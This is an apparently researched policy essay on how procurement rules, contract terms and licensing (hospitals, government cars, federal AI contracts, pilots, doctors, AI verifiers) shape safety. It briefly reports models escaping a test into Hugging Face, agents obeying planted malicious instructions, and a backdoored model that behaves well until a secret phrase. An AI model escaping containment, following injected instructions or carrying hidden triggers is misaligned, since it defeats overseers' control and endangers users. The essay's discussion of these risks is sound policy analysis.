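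The two studies used different hospitals and records, and the larger sample in the second could have revealed an effect the first missed. Many hospitals in the first study may also have been working hard on infections already, leaving less for the rule to improve. Waters and colleagues suggest that the rule worked where hospitals already knew how to prevent harm. Doctors had good evidence that a simple checklist reduced infections from central catheters, but they had no equally reliable way to prevent falls.

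However, a national campaign to spread that checklist began at about the same time as the rule and could have produced the same pattern. The study by Lee and colleagues is less prone to such mistakes because it included an infection that the rule did not cover. Some studies of hospital bills have also found reductions, but they are weaker evidence because the rule gave hospitals a reason to change what they recorded. The money at stake was so small that, if the rule did reduce infections, it probably did so by drawing managers' attention to them.

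Medicare put much more money at risk in October 2014, when two programmes began comparing hospitals' infection rates with national benchmarks. One withholds up to 1% of inpatient payments from the worst performers, and the other can raise or lower payments by up to 2%, according to *Association Between Federal Value-Based Incentive Programs and Health Care–Associated Infection Rates*. A hospital that receives $100 million a year from Medicare for inpatient care could lose up to $1 million under the first programme. Both programmes use infection reports that hospitals send to a national monitoring system. These reports are harder to influence through billing.

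Sankaran, Sukul and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in hospital safety following penalties in the US Hospital Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, compared hospitals that were just bad enough to receive the 1% penalty with hospitals that narrowly avoided it. They found no significant improvement from the penalty. This is good evidence that losing the money does not make a hospital safer in the next year or two, but weaker evidence about the threat of losing it, which applied to both groups. The penalty also falls heavily on hospitals that treat many poor patients. These hospitals tend to have worse results and less money to spend on improving them. England's maternity scheme, by contrast, offers struggling hospitals a grant.

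### From government cars to everyone's cars

Airline surveys and hospital rules tend to protect other customers too, because an airline usually has one maintenance department and a hospital cannot easily limit infection control to patients over 65. But a carmaker can build a safer batch for the government and sell the ordinary version to everyone else, and an AI company can similarly set up a separate model for government customers.

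In August 1964 Congress passed *Public Law 88-515* (1964), which required cars bought by the federal government to meet safety standards. No national law then set such standards for cars in general. In June 1965 the General Services Administration, which buys the government's cars, issued *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965), which set rules for features such as padded dashboards and seat belt anchorages.

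The government bought only a small fraction of the roughly nine million cars Americans bought each year, but several of the features soon became standard on ordinary models. It is hard to know how much the purchase rules contributed. Senate hearings on traffic safety began in March 1965, according to the Federal Highway Administration, and Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a best-selling attack on the car industry, appeared that November. Carmakers could see that national regulation was likely and may have hoped to prevent it.

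President Johnson signed a national vehicle safety law on 9 September 1966, 19 days before the first purchase standard took effect. Government purchasing therefore had little time to change the market by itself. Its clearest contribution was to give regulators standards to copy, since the new law required them to base their first standards on existing ones. For example, the purchase standard for fuel systems took effect in October 1967, and a national standard effectively replaced it less than three months later, according to a 1974 letter from the road safety regulator NHTSA.

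### When a public buyer is too small

A public buyer is too small to change a product when the profit on its orders is less than the cost of meeting its conditions and the supplier has plenty of other customers. Suppose a carmaker makes a $200 profit on each of the 20,000 sedans it sells to the government every year, or $4 million in total. If a safer steering column costs $10 million a year to design and produce, the carmaker is better off losing the contract. It might still make the column if private customers would pay for it, or if state governments and car rental companies asked for it too.

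The General Services Administration had a similar problem. By law, it could pay no more than $1,500 for a new sedan, but prices were rising and the government was asking for more safety equipment. Walberg (1968), writing in a trade magazine, reports that too few companies were bidding. The agency was considering smaller cars, possibly including foreign ones, because it could not pay enough for the cars it had been buying.

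A buyer's influence over a supplier depends on its share of the supplier's income, which can be large even when the buyer's total spending is modest. The Defense Department spent far less on charter flights than Medicare did on hospitals, but some airlines depended heavily on its business. The Air Force required its charter airlines to earn at least 60% of their revenue elsewhere, partly so that they would have spare aircraft in a war. An airline could therefore get up to 40% of its revenue from the military, more than the quarter of their income that hospitals hoped to receive from Medicare in 1966.

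Once national car standards existed, the government stopped asking for much more in the cars it bought than the law required of every car. In 1970 the NTSB urged the General Services Administration to resume setting more advanced standards for its own vehicles. It suggested grades and labels, which could have let other buyers choose the safer versions too.

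## Government contracts for AI systems

The General Services Administration (GSA), which set safety standards for the government's cars in the 1960s, now writes the terms on which many federal agencies buy AI. Its first contract clause for large language models took effect on 19 October 2026. Like the military's rules for charter airlines, the clause lets the government test what it buys and stop using it. But most of the requirements protect government data, and none sets a minimum level of safety for the model.

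### Three White House memoranda

The clause builds on instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money. In April 2025 OMB issued one memorandum on using AI, M-25-21, and another on buying it, M-25-22.

In M-25-21, OMB sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's safety, rights or access to services. This would include software that decides who gets disability benefits, but not a tool that summarises meetings. Agencies had a year to introduce the practices, which include testing, human oversight and appeals for the people affected. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that falls short, according to the National Law Review. It can also grant a waiver but must disclose it publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House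 Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo issued by OMB director Russell Vought, sets the rules for buying AI. Agencies must test products before choosing one, as far as practicable, and contracts must let them keep testing afterwards, for example every quarter. An agency that runs its own tests must use realistic data that the supplier cannot see, so that the supplier cannot prepare the model for the test. The agency may instead let the supplier run the tests, if the agency monitors them closely and gets detailed results. The memo encourages but does not require agencies to make suppliers prove that a new version works before releasing it.

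A third memo, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". It requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers must provide a policy on acceptable uses, a summary of how the developer built and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

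Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls this the federal government's most significant regulation of AI so far, because the government is the world's largest buyer. It also notes that the memo does not ban any particular model. Neither of the two procurement memos applies to national security systems, although the third memo encourages agencies to follow it for those systems.

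### What the clause requires

GSA released the final text of clause 552.239-7001 on 28 September. It applies when a language model is an important feature of what an agency is buying and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The clause covers chatbots and AI agents, but generally not the AI tools contractors use in their own offices. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which let the agency use the terms before completing a formal rulemaking.

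Suppose a housing agency buys a chatbot for tenants from a software company that built it on another company's model. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the software company must protect the agency's data and may not sell it or use it to train models for other customers. If hackers may have reached the data, the company must report the incident within 72 hours of discovering it. The same deadline applies once the company knows of a material violation of the clause.

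The most important notice for safety is the one about changes to the model. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the company must report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails, increases bias, or makes its answers less truthful. Tenants could be using a less safe chatbot for a week before the agency finds out. The company also decides for itself whether a change is material.

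The agency can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend use of the model at any time. If the agency ends the contract because the company broke the terms, the company may have to pay for removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value.

The company must pass its duties on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, but only if they handle government data. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the company must use its best efforts to check that these subcontractors comply, though it can rely partly on their own statements.

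During the consultation, an Nvidia executive argued that obligations should follow the data and not "the model's authorship". This makes more sense for privacy than for safety. If the software company downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and runs it on its own servers, the developer never handles the tenants' data and so would have no obligations. The software company would be responsible for any dangerous flaw introduced in training, although it might be unable to find or fix the flaw.

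The incident rule has a similar gap. It would probably not require a supplier to report that its model had escaped from a test, as OpenAI's models did before breaking into Hugging Face, unless the escape put government data at risk.

### From the March draft to the final clause

GSA began with much broader terms in its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, describe the June draft as a significant revision, although its duties still extended through the whole supply chain.

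| | March | June | September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Scope** | AI of any kind, including AI a contractor uses to do the work | Language models that process government data, with some exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is an important feature |
| **Supply chain** | The contractor answers for every AI provider it uses | Separate duties for developers, operators, integrators and service providers | Duties for AI subcontractors that handle government data |
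| **Foreign AI** | Banned, including components | Allowed in some open-source parts, with safeguards | Exceptions for fully open models and open-source parts, but not for models that publish only their weights |
| **Ideology** | No "ideological dogmas" or built-in partisan judgments | No built-in partisan judgments | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective; the government may test for ideological content |
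| **Suspension** | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| **Cost of removal** | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

Some of the March terms would have been very hard to apply. Mondaq (2026) pointed out that the draft did not explain what counted as foreign control of a component, or how much of a system a company had to make in the United States.

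The final wording on ideology is milder but still vague. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University who considered the earlier version unworkable, was relieved. Suppliers must still provide documents about the "unbiased AI principles" on request. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Suppliers cannot easily test for such content unless the government defines it.

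Accuracy affects safety much more than political neutrality does, since a chatbot that invents a drug dose could kill someone. The ban on training with government data protects privacy, and the rules on foreign AI mainly address spying and sabotage. GSA kept the three terms most likely to prevent other kinds of harm: the right to test, the notice of weaker guardrails and the right to suspend use.

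The effect of these terms will depend on how each agency uses them. The AI clause sets no precise minimum like the flying hours the military requires of charter pilots. An agency could add one to its own contract, such as a minimum score on a test of whether the system gives dangerous advice.

### When the buyer wants fewer safeguards

The March draft would also have made suppliers remove some safeguards. It would have given the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Suppliers would have had to remove any separate filter that blocked requests under company policy, but they would not have had to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training could apparently have stayed.

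Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft pulled back from this licence, and FedScoop's account of the final clause mentions no ban on refusals. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that GSA published the March draft during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over very similar wording.

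The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. It later asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

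The Pentagon's supporters argue that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the country fights, not a software company. The America First Policy Institute adds, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, that a supplier able to withhold or change critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. This is partly an argument about safety, because soldiers could die if a model they relied on refused a request during an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development; Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks. That is much broader than the two uses that most accounts of the failed negotiations describe.

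Anthropic's defenders object mainly to the punishment. The Pentagon could have bought another model, but it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which also stopped its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company could keep its safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also noted that Hegseth announced the decision four days before making the formal finding. The military reportedly kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, which suggests either that the danger was not so urgent or that Claude was hard to replace.

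The government had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts have split. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's public criticism (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns what the company does, not why, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

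The majority's evidence was mixed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court cited tasks Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery, so the court relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. Most software suppliers can also send updates, and the law firm worries that the government could use this reasoning against many other contractors.

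On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings before. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The Pentagon's ban stands for now, but the September ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

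Whoever is right about the law, the dispute has given developers a reason not to put firm limits in their contracts, because a developer with no written limits on autonomous weapons would not have had this disagreement with the Pentagon.

### Chinese models

In a report on 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives recommended barring Chinese AI models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). American companies like these models because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. The chairs warned that removing them later would take years.

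Such a ban could reach further than GSA's clause. If a contractor's programmers use a coding assistant built on a Chinese model, the clause generally does not apply, because the government is not buying the assistant. A ban covering all federal contract work could apply in that case. Many contractors might not know which model their software suppliers use.

Some evidence supports the concern about safety. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, reported on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The center found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where the agents would encounter them.

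That result also shows that the government can measure the danger directly. A buyer could set a limit on how often an agent obeys planted instructions and apply it to every model, which would exclude careless American developers too. The best argument for a rule based on origin is that tests can miss deliberate sabotage. A developer could train a model to behave well until it sees a secret phrase, and testers who did not know the phrase would probably never discover the sabotage.

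### Contract terms in Europe and California

European public buyers can use voluntary model contract clauses that experts wrote with the European Commission's support and updated in March 2025. A full version is for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets welfare benefits, and a lighter version covers the rest. The full version copies many of the duties for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act, so a buyer can require them by contract even where the Act does not yet apply. Under it, the supplier has to manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible, and the buyer can audit whether the supplier does so.

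These clauses address harm to the public much more directly than GSA's clause does. A family wrongly refused benefits would gain more from a check on the training data than from a promise not to reuse the family's file. But a small town that adopts the clauses may have nobody who can do the audit. Europe is also becoming more interested in where technology comes from. The Commission has proposed "sovereignty" requirements for cloud companies that sell to the public sector, according to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog.

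California requires more of the buyer. Under its 2024 guidelines, companies must disclose generative AI in what they offer the state, and a department's chief information officer must assess the risks before buying it. This should prevent departments from acquiring a chatbot unknowingly. However, the guidelines give developers little reason to change their models, because each department assesses the risks of its own use and may simply keep the chatbot away from sensitive work.

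### How much the government can demand

The government spends too little on AI to have much power over the largest developers through payment alone. In July 2025 Anthropic announced a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, or $100 million a year. By February 2026 the company's revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so the agreement accounted for at most 0.7% of it. Government contracts could account for up to 40% of a charter airline's revenue.

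Some agencies have paid almost nothing for AI systems. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered the government a year's use of their chatbots for $1. At that price, an agency cannot put pressure on a developer by withholding payment. The companies presumably expected to gain later sales or a reputation for being safe enough for government work. Publicly rejecting a model for failing a safety test might therefore harm its developer more than withholding payment would.

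The Pentagon's ban was a bigger threat because it also affected other customers. Anthropic estimates that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul (*Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, 2026). But in April the appeals court had called the likely damage "relatively contained" (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). Anthropic kept its restrictions and in November raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history, but a smaller developer might have given in.

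The government also has few suppliers to choose from. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the military's close relationships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Replacing Anthropic took more than half a year. In September the Pentagon still expected to need until October to move all its classified AI work off the company's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

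This shortage would matter just as much to a buyer that wanted more safety. If GSA set a standard that only one developer could meet, agencies would depend on that company and have little power over its prices. If no developer met it, the government would have to lower the standard or do without. GSA could avoid this by announcing a standard a year or two in advance, as it did with its car standards.

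### When suppliers check themselves

Much of the AI clause depends on suppliers' reports about themselves, an approach the military has already tried with cybersecurity. Since the end of 2017, contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information have had to follow 110 security requirements, and for years the Defense Department mostly took their word that they did. In 2019 its inspector general examined a group of contractors and found that they had not consistently put the requirements in place.

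The department then told contractors to score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110. MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its true score was −142, but the company did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. The Justice Department announced in 2025 that MORSECORP would pay $4.6 million to settle the case. The government had gone more than two years without a correct score, though one case cannot show how common such errors were.

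The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began adding to contracts in November 2025. At first, many contractors could assess themselves. The second phase, scheduled to start on 10 November 2026, requires many of those with sensitive information to pass an outside assessment every three years. An outside assessor should catch an error as large as MORSECORP's. But contractors choose and pay their assessors, just as American hospitals choose and pay their accreditors. It is also too early to know whether certification reduces data theft.

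False statements about AI would be harder to prove than false statements about cybersecurity. An assessor can check whether an account requires a second login code, but it is much less clear whether a supplier has made "reasonable efforts" to keep a model accurate. A supplier that ran ten easy tests could also truthfully say that it had tested for dangerous advice. However, the third OMB memo tells agencies to describe its requirements as material to payment, which could help the government sue under the False Claims Act. The Act allows triple damages when a contractor knowingly lies about something that matters to whether it gets paid.

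Agencies need staff who can test models, and such people are scarce. The General Services Administration closed 18F, its in-house team of software specialists, in March 2025. Agencies also have to test often. If a supplier changes its model every month and the agency tests it every quarter, two out of three versions will go untested.

Having every agency hire its own experts would be wasteful. If 20 agencies use the same model, one central team could run the general safety tests after each major change, and each agency would need to check only its own use of the model. OMB has told GSA to create a website where agencies can share advice on buying AI, and agencies could share test results there too.

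## Licensing people and licensing verifiers

Agencies with no one who can test an AI system could rely on people or companies that a licensing authority has already examined. A licence holder keeps the same licence when changing employers, so losing it is usually far worse than losing a job. American governments already license pilots, doctors and reactor operators. Some lawyers now want them to license AI engineers too, and several legislatures have considered licensing private companies to check AI models.

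### How a licence works

Licensing authorities test people before they start work, check on them afterwards and punish serious failures, but they are much stricter in some professions than in others:

| | Airline captains | Doctors | Reactor operators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Entry** | Written and flight tests, a medical examination and usually 1,500 flying hours | Medical school, national exams and at least a year of supervised practice | Training at the plant, a written exam and a practical test |
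| **Later checks** | Simulator or flight checks at least once a year, and regular medical examinations | Courses in most states, but no further exam | A practical test every year and a written exam every two years |
| **Discipline** | The FAA can suspend or revoke the licence | A state medical board can do the same, usually after a complaint | The NRC can fine the operator or revoke the licence |
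| **Power to refuse** | Final legal authority over the flight | Can decline to give treatment they consider harmful | Can shut down the reactor |

A reactor operator's licence covers only a particular plant, and operators must work several shifts there every three months to keep it active. A doctor's licence covers all of medicine, so a dermatologist could legally perform heart surgery. Hospitals therefore have to decide what each doctor is competent to do.

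A licence can also help employees refuse a dangerous order. Suppose an airline tells a captain to take off with ice on the wings. A captain who refuses may be fired and lose $100,000 while looking for another job. Obeying carries, say, a 10% chance that the FAA will find out and revoke a licence worth $2 million in future pay, an average loss of $200,000. The captain loses less by refusing, even leaving aside the danger of a crash. The airline would also struggle to find a replacement, because any other captain who obeyed would risk their licence too.

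If the chance of punishment were 1%, obeying would cost the captain $20,000 on average, and the licence would offer little protection. Medical boards discipline well under 1% of doctors in a typical year. Even a strict authority cannot rely on licence holders to object. The operators who slept in the control room at Peach Bottom were all licensed, and the NRC later fined some of them as well as the company.

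### Midwives and nurse practitioners

Early in the twentieth century, many American midwives had no formal training, and states and cities began to license them at different times. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used these differences as a natural experiment and found that requiring a licence reduced maternal deaths by about 7% and may have slightly reduced infant deaths.

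Around 1920, roughly seven mothers died for every 1,000 births, so a 7% reduction would have saved about one mother per 2,000 births. The effect on midwives' own patients was probably larger, because doctors delivered many of the babies. If midwives delivered a quarter of the babies and their patients accounted for the whole improvement, deaths among those patients would have fallen by about 28%. Places that licensed midwives may also have been improving public health in other ways, but this is less likely to explain the whole result because the laws took effect at different times.

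Examiners could teach midwives precautions that doctors already understood, such as washing their hands and calling for help when a birth went wrong. Once most practitioners have good basic training, extra restrictions may improve safety less while still raising prices. Nurse practitioners, nurses with postgraduate training, can treat patients independently in some American states but need a doctor's supervision in others. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) found that stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16% but had no effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums.

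A randomised trial supports giving nurse practitioners more freedom in routine care. Mundinger, Kane and colleagues (2000) assigned 1,316 patients to either a nurse practitioner or a doctor for primary care, and found no significant difference between the two groups' health after six months.

Emergency care may be different. In *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), David Chan and Yiqun Chen compared similar patients who arrived at Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments when more or fewer nurse practitioners were on duty. Treatment by a nurse practitioner instead of a doctor led to 11% longer stays and 20% more preventable hospital admissions in the next 30 days. A licence that let nurse practitioners handle check-ups but restricted their emergency work might therefore be better than a single rule for both. But even in an emergency, seeing a nurse practitioner could be much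 better than waiting a long time for a doctor.

### The 1,500-hour rule

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The captain responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up instead of pushing it down. He had failed several flight tests and had not told the airline about all of them.

Congress responded by requiring first officers, the second pilots on airliners, to hold the same class of licence as captains. From August 2013 they usually needed 1,500 flying hours, up from a minimum of 250. Military pilots can qualify with 750 hours and graduates of some aviation degrees with 1,000.

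The rule would not have kept either Colgan pilot out of the cockpit, because both had well over 1,500 hours. Supporters, including the main American pilots' union, point out that airline deaths have been extremely rare since 2009. But no American passenger airline had a fatal crash in the four and a half years between the Colgan accident and the start of the rule. Congress also required better stall training and easier access to pilots' records, which address what went wrong in the Colgan accident more directly than the rule does. There have been too few crashes to separate the effects of these changes.

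The drawbacks are easier to see. A new pilot who flies 800 hours a year as an instructor needs more than 18 extra months to qualify. In 2014 GAO reported that 11 of the 12 regional airlines it interviewed had trouble hiring enough pilots, though low starting pay probably contributed. If an airline stops serving a small town because it lacks pilots, some passengers will drive instead, which is much more dangerous per mile.

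Regulators can easily count flying hours, but 1,250 hours of teaching beginners in clear weather may do little to prepare a pilot for a stall in an airliner at night. A simulator test lasting a few hours would directly measure whether the pilot can recover from one.

### Training reactor operators for the wrong accident

The operators on duty at Three Mile Island in 1979 had all passed the NRC's licensing exams, but President Carter's commission on the accident called their training greatly deficient. The training had not prepared them for a valve that stuck open while their instruments seemed to show plenty of water in the reactor.

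Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the leak in time to prevent damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn other plants, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

After the accident, the NRC raised the overall pass mark from 70% to 80% and put more emphasis on practising emergencies in simulators. Plants added an adviser with engineering training to each shift and rewrote their emergency instructions so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first working out the cause.

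Better training was one of several reforms that may have contributed to the later fall in emergency shutdowns. The accident shows that examiners' knowledge of what can go wrong limits how useful a licensing exam can be.

### Licensing AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) that many AI harms begin with engineers who do not know how to build safer systems or whose employers tell them not to. Sharma would require a licence to build commercial AI products. Engineers would write technical standards for different uses of AI and discipline colleagues who broke those standards, much as doctors do.

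Licensing engineers could give safety decisions to people who understand the system and have a reason to resist commercial pressure. An engineer who refused to approve a dangerous model could tell the company that any licensed replacement would risk the same punishment for approving it. Licensing would also allow a model to be checked before release, whereas a court usually considers it only after somebody has been hurt.

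The main weakness of licensing AI engineers is that experts do not yet agree on how to make frontier models safe. Midwifery examiners knew that clean hands prevented infections, but an AI licensing board might have to test knowledge of methods that soon become obsolete. Established engineers could also use the exam to keep out competitors.

Software engineers have shown little interest in a licence they do not need. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes exams for American licensing boards, introduced a software engineering exam in 2013. Only 81 people took it over five sittings, and the council dropped it after April 2019. Civil engineers need a licence to approve plans for many public works, but most software companies can sell their products without a licensed engineer's signature. The exam's failure is therefore weak evidence about what a compulsory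 licence would do.

Hundreds of people may work on a frontier model, so licensing them all could severely restrict the supply of workers. Lawmakers could instead require a few licensed engineers to approve each major training run or release. This would preserve licensed professionals' power to refuse where it matters most, provided the engineers could see all the test results and delay the release.

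### Utah's AI prescription trial

Utah has gone in the opposite direction by letting an AI system do work that normally requires a medical licence. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to the abstract of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy protections. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

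To renew a prescription, a patient pays $4, confirms that they are in Utah and answers questions about their health. The AI checks their prescription history, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. It can renew about 190 common drugs, but not painkillers, ADHD drugs or injections, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

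Doctors must review the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug before Doctronic's AI can handle that class alone. After that, the company will check a random 10%, one of its founders told Fortune (2026). These checks should catch common mistakes but could miss rare ones. Even if doctors found no dangerous errors in the first 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. If the AI later made ten dangerous errors in 100,000 renewals, a 10% sample would include only one of them on average.

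Doctronic has promoted the system by saying it matches doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure comes from 500 urgent care cases that the company itself reviewed, so it does not measure how well the AI renews prescriptions. The state's results for the first five months are more relevant. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They thought 69% of its referrals to a doctor were appropriate, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

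At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of these recommendations. Some disagreements may be minor, and two doctors would not always agree either. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the recommendations. The state has begun an independent review.

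In a fairer test, outside reviewers would judge a mix of the AI's and doctors' decisions without knowing which were which. Researchers should also count the patients who ran out of medicine, since preventing this is one of the trial's main aims. The American Medical Association worries that the AI could miss subtle warning signs or that people with addictions could manipulate it, but patients who cannot get an appointment are also at risk.

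Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the trial, TechTarget reports. The board judges whether doctors are fit to practise, but Utah's AI policy office had approved the trial, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. The state can end Doctronic's special treatment if the company breaks the contract. The company therefore has something to lose, as a licensed doctor does, but no individual at Doctronic risks a career on each prescription renewal.

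Doctronic also has a malpractice policy that covers the AI. It charges $4 a renewal, so a single $1 million claim would equal the fees from 250,000 renewals, which gives both the company and its insurer reason to prevent serious mistakes. But Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace that it is unclear whether Doctronic would be responsible for an error as a doctor would (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026). If a court decided that it was not, the policy might pay out very little.

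### Licensing the companies that check AI

An independent verification organisation is a private body that the state licenses to check whether AI systems meet set safety outcomes. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the underlying idea, which she calls "regulatory markets". Governments would license several private regulators, and AI developers would have to pay one of them for oversight. Supporters believe private regulators could keep up with the technology better than a government agency. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the model to legislators, compares it to financial auditing and product safety certification.

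Connecticut has gone furthest. Its governor signed the General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) in June. Ohio is considering a voluntary licence with a stronger reward for developers (Maisva, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make verification compulsory for the largest developers.

| | Connecticut | Ohio bill | FRONTIER Act |
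| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Status** | Law; trial runs from October 2027 to March 2031 | In a House committee in May 2026 | Introduced in July 2026 |
| **Must developers take part?** | No | No | Yes, if they are very large |
| **Effect in lawsuits over injuries or property damage** | Developers can usually offer the verification as evidence | Courts presume that the developer is not liable | The bill's main purpose is oversight, not a defence in court |
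| **If a verified model proves unsafe** | The state may revoke the verifier's approval if its methods were seriously deficient | The state must revoke the licence after a material harm of the kind the verifier was licensed to prevent | The government must revoke the licence, unless the verifier warned of the problem and the developer failed to fix it |

Fathom describes a system in which the state sets the safety goals. In Connecticut's trial, however, the companies applying to be verifiers propose their own definition of acceptable risk and the measures they will use to test for it. The consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers and can reject weak proposals, but it must run the trial within its existing budget and might have no staff who can recognise a weak one. It must evaluate the trial by the end of 2028, 15 months after the trial begins, which may be too soon to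 learn whether verified models cause less harm.

Verifying its home-repair assistant would give the hardware retailer much more legal protection in Ohio than in Connecticut. If the assistant gave dangerous advice about a boiler and a shopper was injured, the retailer could show a Connecticut jury the verification, and the jury could decide how much it mattered. In Ohio, the shopper would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the injury was caused by misconduct such as acting recklessly, misleading the verifier or ignoring its instructions. Proving ordinary carelessness that the verifier had not noticed would not be enough.

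California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded developers from liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. It failed in 2026. Weil, who favours compulsory insurance instead, objects that without liability, developers have less reason to take worthwhile precautions beyond those needed for certification. They also have less reason to buy insurance, so both the checks and the money that insurance can provide may be lost.

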